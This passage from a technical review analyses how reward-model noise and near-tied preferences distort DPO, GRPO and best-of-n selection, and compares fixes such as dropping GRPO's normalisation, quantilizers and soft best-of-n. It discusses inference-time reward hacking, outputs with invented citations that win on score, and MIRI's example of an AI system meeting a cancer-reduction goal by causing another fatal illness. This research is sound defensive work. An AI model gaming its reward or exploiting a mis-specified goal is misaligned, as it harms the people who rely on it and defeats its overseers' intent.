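| IPO | 5.9% | 11.6% | 20.6% | 6.01 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2, but adjusting for length cuts its win rate from 36.7% to 14.4%, so much of the unadjusted gain probably comes from longer answers. It did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, although the abstract claims consistent improvement over DPO on all three benchmarks. IPO brought no clear benefit. SelectiveDPO helped on one measure and made little difference on the others. With a stronger starting model, SelectiveDPO's length-adjusted win rate was only 3%, against 20% for DPO, but a gap that large suggests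 unsuitable settings more than a flaw in dropping difficult pairs.

Pang and colleagues also tried dropping the close pairs after the DPO stage. Training the model to imitate the preferred outputs in those pairs instead gave a higher length-adjusted win rate and lowered the unadjusted rate only slightly, so the close pairs did contain something useful. But the result is sensitive to the cutoff. When they moved 18,653 pairs into the imitation stage, the adjusted win rate fell to 6.5%, below plain DPO, and with 30,653 pairs it fell to 3.8%, about where the model had started.

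Imitation may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the raters' choices. If both outputs in a near tie are good, imitating either one teaches the model to write good answers. A developer could choose which output to imitate by coin toss, or use both, and might do as well as by following the raters. Pang and colleagues did not test this, but such a test would show whether the labels on their closest pairs contain any information.

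### When rewards only count within a group

Near ties cause a similar problem in reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, handles each prompt as follows.

1. The model generates a group of outputs, for example eight.
2. The reward model or an automatic checker gives each one a reward.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each output's advantage.
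4. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose four outputs get rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. If the rewards are instead 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, the average is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are the same. Training therefore responds as strongly to a difference of 0.01 as to the difference between a right output and a wrong one.

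*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two outputs per prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards removes everything except which reward was higher. This recreates the forced choice, because GRPO discards the reward model's information about how close the outputs are.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect by splitting each reward into true quality and noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, it makes up about 1% of the variance in rewards in a group whose true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 96% in a near-tied group whose true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards makes the advantages equally large in both groups, so the near-tied group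 affects training as strongly as the other even though its advantages are almost entirely noise.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit for the resulting error in each training step. This limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so for the same noise, a group with a tenth of the standard deviation has a limit 100 times higher.

Still, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation evens out the size of updates across prompts and makes training more stable. Developers also need not worry about the scale of the rewards. The division does little harm when an automatic checker marks mathematics answers as right or wrong, because a group's rewards are either identical or clearly different. Among groups of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviations differ by a factor of at most 1.51. With a reward model's finely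 graded scores, the factor has no upper limit, and it is 100 in the example with four outputs.

### Fixes for group rewards

The most direct fix is to subtract the average and leave out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. Another variant, DAPO, changes which groups take part in training, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). It leaves out groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, so it doesn't change how training treats rewards of 0.70 and 0.71.

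*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses a compromise, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts instead of each group's own. The overall scale of the rewards still doesn't matter, but a group's influence depends on its share of the batch's variance. A developer can also round the rewards, so 0.70 and 0.71 become equal. The table shows the advantages for the two groups, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.25.

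| Method | Rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 | Rewards 0.70, 0.71, 0.70, 0.71 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | ±1 | ±1 |
| Subtract the average only | ±0.5 | ±0.005 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | ±2 | ±0.02 |
| Round to the nearest 0.1, then divide by the group's | ±1 | 0 |

Rounding is the least reliable of these. Nearly tied rewards of 0.74 and 0.76 round to 0.7 and 0.8, and the division then restores the difference to full size. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that in a group of eight, one output a single step above the other seven gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as one right answer among seven wrong ones. If rewards 0.01 apart fall at random between steps of 0.1, about a tenth of such groups will straddle a boundary. Rounding therefore reduces how often noise produces a full-strength advantage, but not the size of that advantage.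 Combining rounding with one of the other fixes would avoid this.

Li and colleagues tested removing the division on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 prompts from real users, eight outputs per prompt and scores from a reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The outputs also became slightly more varied.

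With two other rewards that combine quality with diversity, removing the division improved AlpacaEval results by 5.3 and 3.5 points, but it improved Arena-Hard results in only one of the two cases. In mathematics, where answers were scored as right or wrong, the division made little difference, as the theory predicts. Removing it also changes the overall size of the updates, so some of the gain may come from a better learning rate rather than from less noise.

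The effect doesn't always appear. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* compared the two versions on a dataset of survey opinions. They were indistinguishable with two outputs per prompt, and the version with the division was slightly worse with four. The case for dropping the division is strongest where a reward model gives finely graded scores and many groups contain outputs of similar quality. Such groups become more common as training proceeds, because a model that has learned to write good answers produces fewer bad ones.

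Most versions of GRPO add a small number ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and raising ε is another possible fix. If ε is tiny, near-tied groups still get full-size advantages. Raising it to 0.05, roughly the size of the noise in the earlier example, shrinks the advantages to ±0.09 for the near-tied group but only to ±0.91 for the clear one. To set ε sensibly, the developer would need to estimate the reward model's noise, which they could do by checking how often the model disagrees with fresh raters at different score gaps.

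A reward model normally gives the same output the same score every time, so its errors don't vary randomly from run to run. It may, for instance, add 0.01 for every extra paragraph. When outputs are otherwise tied, GRPO with the division turns that hundredth of a point into a full-strength push towards longer answers on every such prompt. Without the division, the push is only a hundredth as strong as in a group with rewards of 0 and 1, and real differences in quality can outweigh it.

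## Is a random pick among good outputs better than the top-scored one?

A reward model's small, consistent errors also matter after training, when a developer uses its scores to choose among finished outputs. In the usual method, best-of-n, the language model writes n outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Keeping the highest-scored output is the right choice if the reward model's errors are about equally large for every output, but a random pick among the good outputs can do better if the highest scores are the most likely to be wrong.

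When a developer uses best-of-n to answer a user, the model generates n outputs and the user sees only the winner. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of leading models also use such methods widely in training, for instance by having the model imitate the winners. Mistakes matter more in training, because the model learns to repeat whatever flaw helped an output win. But a developer can keep several good outputs as training examples, whereas a user usually wants one answer.

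### The winner's curse

Suppose 16 outputs are equally good, and the reward model scores each with a bell-shaped error of standard deviation s. The top score will be too high by 1.77s on average, because that is the average size of the largest of 16 such errors. With 1,000 outputs, it would be too high by 3.24s. In either case, the developer gains nothing by choosing the top-scored output, since the others are just as good.

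When several bidders estimate the value of the same object, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to best-of-n.

As with grant proposals, noise alone is no reason to pick at random. If the outputs' true quality varies as much as the scoring errors do, the top-scored of 16 outputs is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical one. Its score overstates that advantage as 2.5, but a random pick from the 16 would have no expected advantage.

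### When the errors are largest at the top

Reward models learn mostly from ordinary outputs, so they probably score odd ones less accurately. Suppose the 16 outputs are still equally good, but 15 are ordinary, with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and one is odd, with an error of standard deviation 2. The odd output gets the top score about a third of the time, rather than the one time in 16 expected with equal errors, because it is the only one that can be overrated by a lot. If odd outputs also tend to be worse, best-of-n will select bad outputs because the reward model overrates them.

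Generating more outputs raises the risk that the top-scored one is a bad output with an inflated score. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains something, such as an invented citation, that always earns it the highest score, even though it is three standard deviations worse than average. Suppose also that the reward model scores all other outputs without error. The table compares taking the top-scored output with drawing one at random from the top-scored tenth.

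| Outputs generated | Top-scored: chance of a bad one | Top-scored: average quality | Random from top tenth: chance of a bad one | Random from top tenth: average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.49 | 1.0% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.98 | 1.0% | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.71 | 1.0% | 1.71 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.00 | 1.0% | 1.71 |

With 100 outputs, the top-scored one is still better on average than a random pick, but with 1,000 it is much worse. If the bad outputs were very harmful, say 100 standard deviations worse than average, the random pick would be better even with 100 outputs, averaging 0.7 compared with −7.3 for the top-scored one.

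A developer could also generate fewer outputs. In this example, best-of-n performs best with about 70 outputs, averaging 2.01. A random draw from the top 1.5% of a very large sample would average 2.18, so the random rule is slightly better when both are well tuned, but it requires generating far more outputs. Tuning either rule requires some idea of how common the bad outputs are.

### Quantilizers

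Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a random rule called a quantilizer for cases where nobody knows what the score leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by score and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it comes to choose the top-scored action.

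MIRI gives the example of an AI system meant to reduce cancer rates. The system could score very well by causing some other fatal illness, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose that action because people almost never take it.

How unlikely follows from a short derivation. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does, which is zero or more. Drawing only from the top fraction q makes each action in it 1/q times as likely as before, and rules out the rest. So for every action

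Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the trusted distribution's. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the trusted distribution's, however wrong the scores are. The invented citations above are the worst case because they are all in the top tenth, so their share rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

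Best-of-n has a similar limit on harm. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), an output that outscores a share F of the model's outputs becomes n·F^(n−1) times as likely under best-of-n, which is never more than n times. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can therefore each multiply harm by at most ten. But if scores follow a bell curve, the quantilizer's pick averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10. Best-of-n would need 16 outputs to match that, and could then multiply harm by up to 16. MIRI reports Taylor's more general result that quantilizers are optimal among rules with the same limit on harm.

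A developer cannot list every output a language model might write. A commenter in the forum thread *explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling N outputs and drawing at random from the best-scored share. If the developer generates 100 outputs and draws from the top 10, each has at most a one in ten chance of being chosen. The expected harm is then at most a tenth of the combined expected harm of all 100, which is ten times the expected harm of a single sampled output.

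### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect it to be safe: people may forget to penalise some failures when they write down a goal, but they are unlikely to forget mistakes they often make themselves. This is less reassuring for a language model than for a record of careful human work. If the model gives dangerous medical advice once in 1,000 answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could give it up to one time in ten, and if the model does so once in 100, the quantilizer could give it every time.

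The limit also multiplies across a series of choices. A system that quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of steps up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of outputs, such as the top tenth, even when their scores are far apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth includes everything more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so many of the differences in score are large. Picking at random from that group makes sense only if the developer suspects that very high scores are misleading.

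### How fast the damage can grow

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of always giving a good output. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with true quality between 0 and 1, it is

shortfall ≤ C/n + ε·√n

In the simplest case, C is the average number of outputs the language model has to write to produce a good one. The reward model's typical error on that model's outputs is ε.

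The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. The second grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely. If the reward model's worst errors are on those outputs, the mean squared error among the winners can be n times the usual ε², which makes the root-mean-square error ε√n. Suppose one output in ten is good and ε is 0.01. The limit is then about 0.2 for 100 outputs and about 1 for 10,000, which gives no protection. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does get worse at this rate, so the second term is not just a loose estimate.

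### Softer ways to choose

Soft best-of-n gives every output some chance, but a much better one to outputs with higher scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines the chance of output i as

P(i) = e^(r_i/T) / (e^(r_1/T) + … + e^(r_n/T))

where r_i is its score and T is the temperature. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a uniform draw among the n outputs. This is the softmax rule that did worse than the Clipped Linear Lottery on peer reviews, here with only one place to fill.

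As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the distribution with the highest expected score for a given departure from the original model. Getting equally close at a lower temperature takes more outputs. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and T = 1, three outputs are enough to come within 0.1 of that distribution in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. At T = 0.2, the proof requires about 370. But the distribution is ideal only for the reward model's scores, so getting closer to it doesn't help if those scores are wrong.

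Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, which they call inference-time pessimism:

1. Generate n outputs and score them.
2. Find a cutoff such that the outputs' leads over it, divided by a setting β, average 1. Outputs below the cutoff count as zero.
3. Go through the outputs, accepting each with a probability proportional to its lead over the cutoff, and return the first one accepted.

A higher β lowers the cutoff and makes the pick more random. Above the cutoff, the target probabilities rise linearly, as they do in the Clipped Linear Lottery with one place. The table shows the probabilities for four outputs, two of which are nearly tied.

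| Rule | Score 0.90 | Score 0.89 | Score 0.50 | Score 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random from the top half | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-4, T = 0.1 | 52% | 47% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Inference-time pessimism, β = 0.1 | 51% | 49% | 0% | 0% |

With these settings, both softer rules choose randomly between the near-tied outputs with nearly equal probability, and almost never choose the poor ones.

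Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee for their rule doesn't weaken as n grows. It also improves faster than the guarantee for best-of-n as the reward model gets better. If the reward model's error ε falls to an eighth, the bound on their rule's shortfall also falls to an eighth, while the bound for best-of-n with the ideal n falls only to a quarter.

### Where the random rules won and lost

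Huang and colleagues tested their rule with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model, and a budget of 8,192 answers per question. They used GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and MATH (harder mathematics). Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, first for the random rule and then for best-of-n.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
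| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

The random rule beat best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the gap was clearly larger than the margins of error only on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than not selecting at all. With Llama-RM, best-of-n was slightly ahead on all three tasks.

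The comparison also favours the random rule because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, best-of-n at first improved on the base model and declined only as n grew, so a smaller n would have avoided the loss. Huang and colleagues think best-of-n suits tasks where answers are either right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference where quality is a matter of degree.

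Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on scores with a deliberate fault. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B, another small model. The scores matched true quality except at the very top, where higher scores meant lower quality. When the fault affected the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n at its best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. This is expected because, at n = 50, ordinary best-of-n picks a response from the faulty 5% about 92% of the time.

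Their more realistic test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. A larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the true measure of quality. In some runs, the labels had 25% noise. When best-of-n declined after a peak, soft best-of-n could hold the peak value with the right temperature, but best-of-n could also reach it with the right n. In runs where higher scores went with lower quality throughout, it was best not to select at all.

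To find the right setting, the developer needs some outputs that have both a score and a reliable measure of quality, perhaps from a more expensive judge. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses these to search for the point where stronger selection stops helping. It relies on their theorem that, as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once.

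The theorem's claim of a single turning point appears to be too general. Suppose outputs are good if their score is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then gives a good output 92% of the time at n = 8, 10% at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 100,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again as n grows. The theorem holds if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. A developer who isn't sure of that should check several settings instead of relying on a single turning point.

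None of these tests shows that chance itself improves the outputs. If the developer in the Pythia experiment had known that the scores went wrong at the 95th percentile, they could have done better by always taking the best-scored output below it and, like a funder with a trustworthy model, would not have needed to draw lots. Random selection is useful when a developer suspects that the top scores are wrong but doesn't know where the errors begin.

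### Lotteries for people who want different things

When raters want different things, more accurate scores cannot settle which output to give. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a voting rule called a maximal lottery for such cases. The rule assigns each output a probability so that no single output or other lottery would beat this lottery on average in majority comparisons.

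Its probabilities come from the margins between pairs. Suppose 100 people compare three outputs. A beats B by 60 votes to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45, so the margins are 20, 40 and 10. Every output loses to another, so no fixed choice is safe from a majority that wants something else. The lottery balances the wins and losses, which with three outputs in a cycle means giving each a chance in proportion to the margin between the other two:

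- A gets 40/70, or 57%.
- B gets 10/70, or 14%.
- C gets 20/70, or 29%.

Against this lottery, A beats B by 20 votes 14% of the time and loses to C by 10 votes 29% of the time, so its average margin is zero. B and C also average zero against it.

If one output beats every other, a maximal lottery gives it a 100% chance of being picked, however small its majorities. With only two outputs, the one that wins 51 to 49 is therefore always picked, and two changed votes could reverse the result. So a maximal lottery doesn't solve the problem of noise in near ties. It still works with raters who have no preference and choose at random, because their votes add equally to both sides on average, provided the outputs are shown in random order.

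Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 invented comparisons between colours. In one test, three-fifths of the population preferred blue to red and red to green, and the rest preferred red to green and green to blue. After standard training with a reward model, Gemma chose red almost every time, because red wins more comparisons overall. After training with a method that approximates a maximal lottery, it chose blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green, standard training also led Gemma to choose blue, although the population's preferences between red and blue were the same.

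Red may not be a mistake, since nobody ranks it last, while two-fifths of the population rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that standard reward training tends to favour compromises that no group strongly objects to. Critics of the underlying voting rule object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

In another test, the preferences formed a cycle. Standard training settled on one arbitrary colour, while the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time. But each user gets only one answer, and the lottery doesn't raise average satisfaction. For example, suppose Ana prefers red to blue to green, Bob green to red to blue, and Carla blue to green to red. If the model always answers red, Ana gets her first choice, Bob his second and Carla her last. Any other colour also gives one person their first choice, one their second and one their last. The lottery's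 only benefit is that the same person doesn't get their last choice every time.

That can be a good reason to draw lots, but if the context shows that the user is Ana, the model can answer red. Otherwise, it can often ask the user or offer two versions. A lottery makes sense when the model can do neither and the answers can't be combined. It is a bad way to answer a factual question on which raters disagree because some of them are wrong, since it would deliberately give some users the wrong answer.
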